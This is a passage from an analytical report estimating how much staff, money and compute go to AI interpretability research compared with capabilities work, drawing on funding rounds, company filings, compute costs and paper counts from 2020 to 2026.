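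It is also unclear whether the fund will continue at this size. Government Technology reported that a second round would open in summer 2026. But an August copy of *The Alignment Project*, on the UK AI Security Institute's own site, said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The institute's site is the better source for its plans. Its Challenge Fund offered smaller grants, of £50,000 to £200,000, for any research within the institute's remit. Yearly figures for British interpretability funding would therefore probably rise sharply with the Alignment Project's awards and might fall afterwards. Spreading the £27 million over the years the projects actually run would smooth out the jump.

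### Goodfire's investors

Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies, hoping a few will become very valuable. Goodfire, the start-up with 29 of the 122 interpretability staff on McAleese's list, raised far more from such firms than any named grant or public programme has provided for interpretability.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital |
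| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Menlo Ventures, Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt |

The two rounds raised $200 million in about ten months, five times what Open Philanthropy planned to spend on all 21 areas of its 2025 call. Resect AI's reported $25 million round in September 2026 would bring the total to $225 million.

Anthropic's investment in Goodfire is unusual because a frontier company was paying for interpretability work at another company. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning opaque networks into systems that people can understand and steer. Goodfire did not say how much each investor put in, so Anthropic's part could range from a token amount to several million dollars. The investment also differs from research spending because Anthropic received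 shares, which it may eventually sell at a profit. A combined total should count the investment once, as money Goodfire received, and not again as Anthropic's own interpretability spending.

The second round valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. A valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what investors paid for their share. Goodfire received $150 million in this round, so counting the valuation as interpretability funding would overstate the amount raised more than eightfold.

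The $150 million is a commitment, not a year's spending. If each of Goodfire's 29 people in 2025 cost $500,000 a year, including computing, the company would have spent about $14.5 million annually, and its first $50 million would have lasted more than three years. It raised the $150 million less than a year after that first $50 million, most likely because it planned to grow quickly, and it was recruiting at the time. Its computing needs were probably growing too. In February 2026 it published work on recording the internal activity of a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training).

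Part of the money pays for products. Goodfire said that the first round would support both research and Ember, a platform that lets customers inspect and adjust a model's internal features. By the second round, it had a broader platform for designing and monitoring models, which both its researchers and its customers used for experiments. An engineer improving that platform might therefore be doing research and product development at the same time.

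The platform's two main uses are hard to classify, for different reasons. Goodfire used interpretability to train a language model to produce half as many hallucinations, or invented statements. Identifying the relevant internal activity was interpretability work, but the purpose was to make a model more reliable. Under the rule of sorting work by its main aim, much of that training would count as capabilities work. A company might well buy it for the same reason it buys a more accurate model.

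The other use is scientific discovery. Goodfire worked with the company Prima Mente to examine a model trained on biological data, and found a new class of biomarkers, measurable signs that could help doctors detect Alzheimer's disease. The work is interpretability under the usual definition, because the researchers explained a model by studying its internals. But it probably contributes less to understanding large language models than the Dallas experiment does, so someone interested in Amodei's race between interpretability and model intelligence might reasonably leave it out.

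Goodfire also continued what it called foundational research, which studies how neural networks operate and has no immediate customer. It did not publish how it divided its money among research, products and administration. The table shows how much the second funding round would provide for interpretability research each year, in millions of dollars, under different assumptions.

| Time over which Goodfire spends $150 million | All of it on research | Half on research | A quarter on research |
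|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 75 | 38 | 19 |
| Three years | 50 | 25 | 13 |
| Four years | 38 | 19 | 9 |

The highest result is eight times the lowest. The middle figure in the table, $25 million a year, seems a reasonable working estimate, because Goodfire describes itself as a research lab but also has customers and investors to satisfy. This is more than the rough estimates for the transparency areas of Open Philanthropy's call ($5 million to $13 million) and for interpretability's part of AI Forge ($1.5 million to $6 million a year). Even the lowest figure in the table, $9 million, exceeds the top of the AI Forge range.

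The funding total depends heavily on one company, Goodfire. If Goodfire moved most of its staff to customer projects, or another company bought it, outside funding for interpretability could fall by tens of millions of dollars a year, even if no foundation or government changed its plans. A new investment round could also quickly double the total. Foundations decide more slowly and spread their money among more recipients, so their grants are better evidence of how widely the field is supported.

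Investors need a product that customers will pay for, so they have little reason to support a study of toy models that might be useful in ten years. A foundation can fund that study, but it may not be able to match the salary that a start-up or frontier company offers the person best placed to do it. The $743,500 gift to Stanford would cover about seven doctoral students for a year at $100,000 each, but fewer than two people at the $500,000 each assumed for Goodfire. The combined dollar total of university grants and venture rounds is therefore a poor guide to the number of researchers it supports.

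## What companies spend on more capable models, and the computing power interpretability gets

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the first half of 2025. These figures are among the most reliable for any frontier company because Anthropic filed them with a regulator, but they combine the cost of research with the cost of serving customers.

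### Anthropic's accounts

Tom's Hardware estimated the research part by subtracting what Anthropic spent on serving paying customers and the most it could have spent on free users. The remainder must have gone on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

| Use of compute ($ billion) | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
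| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Spending on research and internal use grew about fivefold and rose from roughly half of the bill to two-thirds, while the cost of serving paying customers slightly more than doubled.

The $5.93 billion still includes some spending outside capabilities, such as safety research and the use of Claude by finance and sales staff. But much of the internal use is probably close to capabilities work. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and some of that code trains the next model.

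For earlier years, revenue plus the operating loss equals total operating expenses, which is the most Anthropic can have spent on capabilities. The revenue and losses for 2023 to 2025 come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The 2025 compute figure comes from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, which described it as a threefold rise on 2024. The 2026 figures come from CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

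| Period | Operating expenses ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.59 | – |
| 2024 | 3.37 | about 2.4 |
| 2025 | 12.65 | 7.33 |
| First nine months of 2026 | 34.50 | 18.81 |

The upper limit gets looser over time because the totals include more spending that doesn't go towards more capable models. The 2025 total includes $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, and the 2026 total includes about $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches donations. Sales and marketing also accounts for a much larger share of spending than it used to.

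Before Anthropic filed its figures, The Information reported estimates of how the company's 2025 spending was split. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI companies, used those reports to put Anthropic's spending at $4.1 billion on training its models and about $2.7 billion on running them for customers. The total of $6.8 billion is about 7% below the $7.33 billion Anthropic later filed. Splitting the filed total in the same proportion gives about $4.4 billion for research and training in 2025.

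Anthropic amended its filing on 2 November 2026 to add the third quarter. It spent $9.86 billion on compute that quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to Sacra's investment research profile *Anthropic*. About $5 billion of that paid for short-term capacity, which costs considerably more than capacity under long contracts, so the bill grew faster than the amount of computing Anthropic bought.

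The third-quarter figure has no published split between research and serving customers. If research kept its two-thirds share, spending on it was about $12 billion over the nine months. I wouldn't rely much on this estimate, because Anthropic may have bought the expensive short-term capacity mainly to meet customer demand.

The amendment also gave the total of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, which the first version had left blank. The total is about $895 billion, nearly all for compute. Sacra lists $69.8 billion of it as due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's compute bill for the previous twelve months was about $21.8 billion, so the contracts it has already signed could triple that bill within a year. Anthropic can cancel some of them. Its deal with SpaceXAI, for instance, allows either side to cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

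These figures may soon be harder to compare because Anthropic is changing how it gets its chips. It has mostly rented computing power and recorded the cost as it used the machines. It is now starting to buy chips and install them in rented data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Companies normally spread the cost of equipment they own over the years they expect to use it, so in a year of heavy buying, Anthropic's compute expense could rise much less than the cash it pays out.

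### OpenAI's accounts and the cost of a training run

OpenAI's filing for a share sale is confidential, but its audited accounts leaked in June 2026. Zitron (2026) published them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO*, the Financial Times reported matching totals from its own sources.

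| OpenAI ($ billion) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total | 12.48 | 34.00 |

OpenAI's spending on research and development grew by 146% in a year. It paid $10.59 billion of the 2025 figure to Microsoft, which Zitron believes was most likely the cost of training models. The other $8.6 billion presumably covers researchers' pay, including any shares, as well as data and computing from other suppliers. Some of it pays for safety research, and some of that for interpretability, but the accounts don't list either separately.

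Epoch AI broke down OpenAI's computing costs for 2024 using documents the company showed investors. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on computing for training and $1.8 billion on running models for users. It also recorded $1 billion for research computing, which was one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion and added the $3 billion for training, for a total of about $5 billion of computing for research and development. If the period was three years, the same method would give $6 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures also include a forecast for the last quarter.

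The $5 billion estimate fits the audited accounts reasonably well, since it would be 64% of that year's research and development expense. Epoch AI's later projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2025 was too low, because the company recorded more than that in research and development costs from Microsoft alone.

Only a small part of capabilities spending goes to final training runs, meaning the single long run that produces the public version of each model. Epoch estimated that the final runs for all the models OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025 cost about $500 million.

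GPT-4.5 was the most expensive of them. Epoch estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Running 70,000 chips for 125 days at $2 per chip per hour would take 210 million chip-hours and cost $420 million.

The rest of the $5 billion went on trial runs, artificial training data, models that OpenAI never released and other research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) checked whether OpenAI was unusual. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their research computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong, and both had published most of their models.

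| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The error margins are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. The figures are also shares of money, which differ from shares of calculations because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Still, all three companies spent most of their research computing budgets on something other than final runs.

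An interpretability project looks larger when compared with a model's final training run than with all of the company's research computing. For example, if the final run took a tenth of the company's research computing, a project that used 5% as much computing as that run took only 0.5% of the total.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, which is consistent with the $17.2 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft for all purposes that year. Like Anthropic's contracts, the $50 billion is a commitment rather than actual spending, and it covers customers' use of ChatGPT as well as research.

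### Capital expenditure

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft own much of the hardware used for this work. The table shows their capital expenditure, which is what a company spends on buildings, machines and other assets that last for years. The figures are the purchases of property and equipment listed in their annual reports. Microsoft's financial year ends in June.

| Capital expenditure ($ billion) | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
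|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 22 | 31 | 53 |
| Amazon | 40 | 64 | 83 |
| Meta | 15 | 31 | 37 |
| Microsoft | 15 | 24 | 44 |
| Total | 93 | 150 | 217 |

These numbers are the least precise measure available of how much the industry spends on more capable AI, but people often use them, partly because they are public, quarterly and enormous. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery equipment. All four companies also build data centres for purposes unrelated to frontier models, such as storing other businesses' files or choosing which advert to show.

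Epoch AI estimated that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing power, and guessed that their frontier AI teams use roughly half of that share. The rest serves Google's cloud customers and systems that recommend videos and posts. The AI teams use their half to answer users' questions as well as to train models.

Adding capital expenditure to the AI companies' spending also counts the same chips twice. Microsoft pays to build a data centre, and OpenAI then pays Microsoft to use it. The $10.59 billion in OpenAI's accounts is partly rent on equipment that already appears in Microsoft's capital expenditure, possibly for an earlier year.

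Capital expenditure understates how quickly spending on frontier AI has grown. It rose by about 24% a year at the four companies between 2020 and 2024, whereas Anthropic's compute bill tripled in 2025 alone. The four companies were already spending $93 billion in 2020, mostly on things other than frontier AI, so their total grew more slowly than the AI part.

Spending on computing for research and training is the closest measure of capabilities work, because it excludes spending on serving customers and on buildings. Anthropic's $5.93 billion and Epoch's $5 billion for OpenAI are both figures for this spending. The next closest measure is a company's total research and development expense, which includes safety staff and probably some product engineering. It also includes salaries, so it is the better measure to compare with an interpretability budget that is mostly salaries. Computing spending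 alone leaves out the pay of several thousand people.

### What an interpretability project costs in computing

No frontier company publishes how much computing power its interpretability researchers use. Anthropic (2026) listed safety and interpretability research first among the expected uses of the $65 billion it raised in May, ahead of more computing power and new products, but gave no amounts. The costs of individual projects are better evidence of how much computing power interpretability research gets.

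Gemma Scope is one of the best-documented examples of the computing power used for interpretability. Google DeepMind released it in 2024 as a free collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of open models with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. It covers every layer of the two smaller models and a few layers of the largest. DeepMind reported that training the collection took about 15% as much computing as training the 9-billion-parameter model, and required storing about 22.5 million gigabytes (20 pebibytes) of recorded model activity.

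The 15% figure compares the computing power used for work on three models with that used to train one of them. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepMind trained the three models on 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens, so their final training runs together took roughly 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Gemma Scope took about 6.6 × 10²², or 2.5% of that. Google presumably used several times more computing power for all its research on Gemma 2 than for the final runs, as did the companies Denain and Wu studied, which would put Gemma Scope's share below 1%.

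The calculations were cheap. Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars by dividing the number of operations by a chip's actual speed to get chip-hours, then multiplying by an hourly price. With chips running at a quarter of their top speed and costing $2 an hour, Gemma Scope would have needed about 74,000 chip-hours and cost about $150,000. Its chips may have run much less efficiently, because chips processing sparse autoencoders spend a lot of time waiting for stored data. At a tenth of the assumed speed, the cost would be about $1.5 million.

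Storage could easily cost more. At a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month, 20 pebibytes would cost about $450,000 a month. Google pays less because it owns its storage, but a university group wouldn't have that saving.

DeepMind followed it in December 2025 with Gemma Scope 2, for the newer Gemma 3 models. The researchers stored about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as before, and trained interpretability tools with more than a trillion parameters in total.

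### Why the cost grows with the model

To train sparse autoencoders on a model, a researcher first has to run text through it. This takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with twice as many parameters needs twice as much computation. Many recent models need less computation than their size suggests because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion per token.

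All trillion parameters still have to be in memory, because the next token may use different ones. At one byte per parameter, that takes about 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes, so the researcher needs at least two servers before she can record anything.

Next she records the activity. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers whose length is called the model's width. The amount to store is the number of tokens multiplied by the number of layers, the width and the bytes per number. The table assumes two bytes per number and one recording per layer.

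| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | Storage for a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, smallest | 2.6 billion | 26 | 2,304 | 120 terabytes |
| Gemma 2, middle | 9 billion | 42 | 3,584 | 301 terabytes |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 61 | 7,168 | 874 terabytes |

Recording a model's activity is expensive, but the storage required grows much more slowly than the model. Kimi K2 has almost 400 times as many parameters as the smallest Gemma 2 model, but its recorded activity needs only about seven times the storage. This is because doubling a model's width doubles the activity it produces but roughly quadruples the parameters in each layer, and because Kimi K2 leaves many of its parameters unused for any given token. The slower growth helps explain how a start-up like Goodfire could publish work in February 2026 on recording the activity of a trillion-parameter model, though only a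 few companies can train one.

If the researcher needs to record only one layer of Kimi K2, storage for a billion tokens drops from 874 terabytes to 14. She can avoid almost all storage by training the autoencoder while the model runs and discarding the model's activity, but then she has to run the model again for every new autoencoder.

The computing power needed to train sparse autoencoders can grow quickly. A sparse autoencoder uses one set of parameters to turn the model's activity into features and another to turn the features back into activity, so its parameter count is twice the model's width multiplied by the number of features. For the middle-sized Gemma 2 model, an autoencoder with 131,000 features at one layer has about 940 million parameters. Training one at each of the 42 layers brings the total to 39 billion, more than four times the size of the model itself.

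The autoencoders take relatively little compute because they train on far less text than the model. If each one trains on 8 billion tokens, a thousandth of what the model trained on, the whole set takes about 0.4% as much compute as the model's training. But nobody knows in advance how many features to ask for or how sparse to make them. DeepMind therefore trained autoencoders at several settings, and also at more than one point within each layer. It released over 2,000 of them, and training that many raised the figure to 15%.

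In 2024, Anthropic searched for up to 34 million features in one of its models and found only a small subset of the concepts the model had learned. It judged that finding the full set with the same technique would take far more computing power than training the model had. OpenAI's 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4, released the same year, did not fully capture that model's activity either. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

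If those judgements still hold, an interpretability team trying to describe a frontier model completely could use as much computing power as the company would give it, but few researchers now attempt a complete description. A probe for one concept at one layer of Kimi K2 needs about 7,000 parameters, whereas a sparse autoencoder with 115,000 features at the same layer needs 1.6 billion. When Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned from reverse-engineering towards practical monitoring, it may have needed less computing power, even if its staff and importance did not shrink.

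Using language models to do researchers' work adds a newer cost. At an assumed one cent per label, having a model label the more than 30 million features in Gemma Scope would cost over $300,000, about twice my estimate for the training calculations. Automating this work can therefore save money on staff but increase spending on computing.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI is the only frontier company to have publicly promised a specific share of its computing power to safety research. In July 2023 it announced a new team, Superalignment, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the four years.

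Interpretability was one part of the plan, which also included methods for supervising systems that people can't easily check and tests of whether a weak model can train a stronger one. Interpretability would therefore have received less than 20% even if the promise had been kept in full.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute when it makes such a promise. It owes the team 20 units over four years, or five a year if it spreads them evenly. If the company is using 200 units a year by the third year, the team's five are 2.5% of the total. "Secured" could also include contracted capacity that had not been built yet, which would make the promise larger. OpenAI never published the base figure.

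In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both left, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Insiders had been unsure how OpenAI meant to count the 20%, which could have been provided in equal amounts each year or mostly in the fourth year.

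I think OpenAI's four-year promise of compute is evidence of what the company was willing to announce in 2023, and it should not go into any estimate of what safety research received. A four-year schedule could justify a slow start, but that defense is weak because OpenAI closed the team with more than three years left. Former colleagues of a team that has just collapsed are not neutral sources, but Leike said publicly and under his own name that compute was short.

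Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, or almost $7 of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. An interpretability team that asks for $10 million of chips might therefore be asking the company to give up as much as $70 million in sales. Capabilities researchers' requests also compete with sales, but they can promise a better product in return.

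### What academics can use

Many university researchers can't run a large model at all. The National Deep Inference Fabric is meant to solve this by keeping large open models running on shared hardware, so that each university doesn't have to load its own copy. David Bau's group at Northeastern University runs the service with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation.

A researcher writes an experiment on her own computer using NNsight, a free software package, and the service does the heavy calculation and sends back only the results she asked for. For example, she might have it run a sentence through a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, replace the activity at layer 40 with activity from another sentence, and return the model's new answer. This is the same kind of intervention as the Texas-for-California swap. For small experiments, the service removes nearly all of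 the hardware cost.

A shared service works well for experiments that take little computing, such as swapping a model's internal activity in a few hundred sentences, because many people can take turns. It can't readily support everyone who wants to train sparse autoencoders at every layer, which requires billions of tokens and hundreds of terabytes. Some researchers can apply for more computing time through the National AI Research Resource pilot, which the National Science Foundation started in 2024 to distribute computing time from government agencies and companies. Interpretability researchers compete for that time with researchers from every other field that uses AI.

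The National Deep Inference Fabric operates on a much smaller scale than a frontier company. If it spent its entire $9 million on chips at $2 an hour, it would get 4.5 million chip-hours. On the lower of Epoch's estimates for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's 40,000 chips would have used that many in less than five days.

This gap matters less than it seems for a lot of interpretability research, since a small open model is enough to test many ideas. It matters more for testing whether a method still works on the largest models. For that work, academics lack access to some of the models as well as chips. The service can host only models whose developers have released the parameters, so it can't offer Claude or OpenAI's flagship GPT models. An academic who wants to examine the internals of those models needs the company's permission, however much computing power she has.

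## The ratios and their growth since 2020

Interpretability is about 0.1% to 3.3% of capabilities work, depending on the comparison. In the table below, each ratio is the narrow interpretability figure as a percentage of the capabilities figure or its nearest substitute. "Good" means both numbers are based on data from the organisation that did the work, "fair" means they come from a systematic search of public records, and "poor" means at least one is an outsider's estimate. An empty cell means no usable figure exists.

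| Pair | Narrow count | Wide count | Capabilities figure or substitute | Date | Ratio | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Anthropic | 40 | | about 1,200 technical employees | September 2025 | 3.3% | Poor |
| People, worldwide | 150–250 | 220–660 | | Autumn 2025 | | |
| Dollars, Anthropic | $16–80 million in pay | | $4.4 billion | 2025 | 0.4–1.8% | Poor |
| Dollars, outside funding | $25 million a year | about $50 million a year | $23.6 billion | 2025–26 | 0.1% (wide: 0.2%) | Poor |
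| Computing, Gemma Scope | 6.6 × 10²² operations | | 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations | 2024 | 2.5% | Good |
| Computing, Anthropic | | | at least $5.93 billion | First half of 2026 | | |
| Papers, five conferences | 100 | | 3,720 on language models | 2025 | 2.7% | Fair |
| Papers, three conferences | about 210 | | about 12,200 on all topics | 2025 | 1.7% | Fair |
| Papers, Web of Science | 23 | 1,963 | | 2024 | | |

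The only "good" ratio compares a single project, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, with final training runs alone, so it overstates interpretability's share of research computing.

The outside-funding row is the least reliable. Its narrow figure is a working estimate of Goodfire's research spending, and its wide figure adds the highest estimates for Open Philanthropy's funding call, Schmidt Sciences' pilot and DARPA's AI Forge. Both are compared with $23.6 billion, which is OpenAI's research and development expense for 2025 plus Anthropic's estimated spending on research and training compute. Most of the interpretability money is for 2026, when the two companies spent more, so even 0.1% is probably too high.

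Nobody has counted the world's capabilities researchers, so the worldwide staff figures can't be turned into a ratio. Companies have the figures for computing but don't publish them. Anthropic's draft prospectus didn't disclose its spending on safety research, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Filing* (2026), let alone on interpretability. The capabilities figures are also provisional, because the 2026 interim accounts are unaudited (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

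### A payroll estimate for Anthropic

Anthropic is the only frontier company that has published both the size of its interpretability team and detailed financial accounts. Multiplying the team's size by a cost per person gives a rough estimate of its payroll.

The accounts are a starting point for estimating that cost. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, or about $322,000 per employee, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). At that rate an employee costs almost $1.3 million a year, nearly two-thirds of it in stock. A year earlier, quarterly personnel spending was $489 million. Anthropic had roughly 1,960 employees then, so the average cost was about $1 million a year, or a little under $400,000 without stock if stock was the same share.

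These averages include recruiters and sales staff. Interpretability researchers probably cost more, because other AI companies want to hire them. The table therefore uses a range of $400,000 to $2 million per researcher. The top figure is based only on the assumption that a researcher costs twice the average.

In April 2024, Anthropic said its interpretability team had 17 people. McAleese estimated that it had 40 in September 2025. Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on compute in 2024. If research and training made up 60% of that, the same share as in 2025, they cost about $1.4 billion.

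| Cost per person | 2024: 17 people | Share of $1.4 billion | 2025: 40 people | Share of $4.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $6.8 million | 0.5% | $16 million | 0.4% |
| $1 million | $17 million | 1.2% | $40 million | 0.9% |
| $2 million | $34 million | 2.4% | $80 million | 1.8% |

The ratio falls by about a quarter between the two years in every row, because the team grew 2.4-fold while research spending tripled. But this assumes that a researcher cost the same in both years. If the cost rose by 30%, which is quite possible, the ratio didn't fall. Anthropic's average cost per employee rose by 29% in the year to September 2026, and much of that cost is stock, which gets more expensive to grant as the company's valuation rises.

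The estimate also compares the interpretability team's pay with spending on computing alone. A fairer version for 2025 adds the pay of all 1,200 technical employees to the denominator. At $1 million each, their pay totals $1.2 billion, which raises research spending to $5.6 billion and lowers the team's share to 0.7%.

The 0.7% figure excludes the computing power the team used. Dividing $4.4 billion of compute among 1,200 technical employees gives about $3.7 million each per year. If the 40 interpretability researchers had used that average amount, the team would have cost about $187 million, or 3.3% of the total. The true share of spending in 2025 was therefore probably between 0.7% and 3.3%. It would be higher only if interpretability researchers used more compute than the average technical employee, which seems unlikely at a company where training runs use so much of it.

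Headcount ratios could also become harder to interpret if capabilities and interpretability teams hand different shares of their work to Claude, because the ratios count only people. Rai reports that the amended filing shows Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has exceeded its monthly personnel costs excluding stock since April 2026. Those prices overstate the cost to Anthropic, which kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of the year, Tom's Hardware estimates.

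### How a ratio changes over time

Two growth rates determine how the ratio changes:

ratio after *n* years = starting ratio × ((1 + interpretability growth) / (1 + capabilities growth))ⁿ

Growth rates go in as decimals, so 50% a year is 0.5 and a doubling is 1.

A hypothetical company spends $1 million a year on interpretability and $100 million on capabilities, a ratio of 1%. Its interpretability budget doubles every year and its capabilities budget quadruples, so the ratio halves each year. After three years, the company spends $8 million on interpretability, eight times as much as at the start, and $6.4 billion on capabilities. The ratio is then 1% × (1/2)³, or 0.125%.

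Only a few real series have a usable figure for both sides at two dates.

| Series | Period | Interpretability growth per year | Comparison growth per year | Ratio at start | Ratio at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's team against all its employees | Start of 2023 to September 2025 | 88% | 213% | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| Conference papers against all accepted papers | 2023 to 2025 | 177% | 28% | 0.11% | 0.51% |
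| Conference papers against papers on language models | 2023 to 2025 | 177% | 99% | 1.4% | 2.7% |

Interpretability's share of Anthropic's staff fell by three-quarters, while the share of conference papers about interpretability rose almost fivefold. Both can be true because the papers come from universities and companies worldwide, and Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability work outside conferences.

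The decimals in the Anthropic row overstate its precision, because the starting team size of about seven and the date of the 85-employee figure are both inferred. Technical employees probably made up a larger share of staff in 2023 than in 2025, because Anthropic had few customers in 2023. If so, interpretability's share of technical staff fell somewhat less steeply than its share of all staff.

The formula can also show what an unpublished number would have to be. Anthropic grew from about 1,960 employees to 5,300 in the year to September 2026. To remain at 2.0% of staff, a team of 40 would have had to grow to about 108. If it had kept growing at 88% a year, it would have had about 75 people, or 1.4% of staff.

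None of these series goes back to 2020. The count of interpretability papers on arXiv does, and it grew by 81% a year, but it has no matching total for AI research. Interpretability's share could have fallen only if AI papers as a whole had grown faster than that. The five conferences grew by 28% a year between 2023 and 2025. If AI papers on arXiv grew at that rate throughout, interpretability's share of them rose almost sixfold in five years.

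The calculation can't be done with the other series. McAleese's list, the shallow reviews and ETO's data on safety articles don't measure the same thing from year to year. Grants and investment rounds have usable amounts only for 2025 and 2026. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have never published a team size, and the only figure for computing is the one for Gemma Scope.

Growth in capabilities spending is much better documented. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were 329% higher than a year earlier, according to Financial Express. An interpretability budget would have had to more than quadruple over the same period to grow as fast.

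### Definition, denominator and starting year

Choices that look like details can change the result tenfold, even at one company in one year.

| Calculation for Anthropic, 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| 40 people against about 1,200 technical employees | 3.3% |
| 40 people against about 1,960 employees of all kinds | 2.0% |
| 20 people against about 1,200 technical employees | 1.7% |
| 20 people against about 1,960 employees of all kinds | 1.0% |
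| $40 million in pay against $4.4 billion of research and training compute | 0.9% |
| $40 million in pay against $7.33 billion of all compute and infrastructure | 0.5% |
| $40 million in pay against $12.65 billion of operating expenses | 0.3% |

The rows with 20 people are based on the assumption that McAleese's figure covered all of Anthropic's technical safety staff and that half of them worked on interpretability. A wide count would be higher, but nobody has published one for Anthropic.

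The definition of interpretability matters most for papers, where it can change the Web of Science count for 2024 by a factor of 85. Using a classifier instead of a keyword search changes interpretability's share of conference papers by a factor of about three. No plausible error in the total number of papers would change the share that much.

The share of Anthropic's staff on its interpretability team fell at a similar rate whether measured from the start of 2023 (40% a year) or from April 2024 (about 38% a year). The second figure assumes that the company had 300 employees at the end of 2023 and grew at a steady rate to about 940 a year later. It would then have had roughly 420 employees in April 2024, and the interpretability team of 17 would have been 4% of them. That share halved over the next 17 months.

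The growth rate of interpretability papers on arXiv also changes little with the starting year, at 81% a year from 2020 and 76% from 2021. The growth rate of the conference keyword count varies much more. The count grew by 177% a year from 2023, but by 270% in 2025 alone, because it was only 27 in 2024. Quoting only the 2025 figure would be accurate but would make the growth look more dramatic.

Using capabilities spending as the denominator can also hide changes in what a company does. In 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its security, The Indian Express (2026) reported. Anthropic must pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not it uses it, so such a delay might barely reduce capabilities spending even though some capabilities work stopped.

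### Published ratios of safety to capabilities

The best-known ratios cover AI safety as a whole, of which interpretability is only a part.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) compared 300 alignment researchers with "plausibly" 100,000 capabilities researchers, a ratio of about 1:300. The 300 matches McAleese's 2022 estimate, whose lower and upper bounds would give ratios of 1:1,010 and 1:179 with the 100,000 held fixed. The 100,000 has much weaker support. Aschenbrenner said that 30,000 people had attended ICML, but ICML 2024 drew 9,095, including those online. The ratio also compares a list of people at safety organisations with a guess at everyone in machine learning, many of whom don't try to make general models more capable. It was reasonable to say in 2023 that capabilities researchers greatly outnumbered alignment researchers, but 1:300 is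 not a reliable measurement of the ratio.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at a conference in Toronto in June 2023 that 99 very smart people were trying to make AI better for every one working out how to stop it taking over. He was giving his impression and did not base the ratio on a count.

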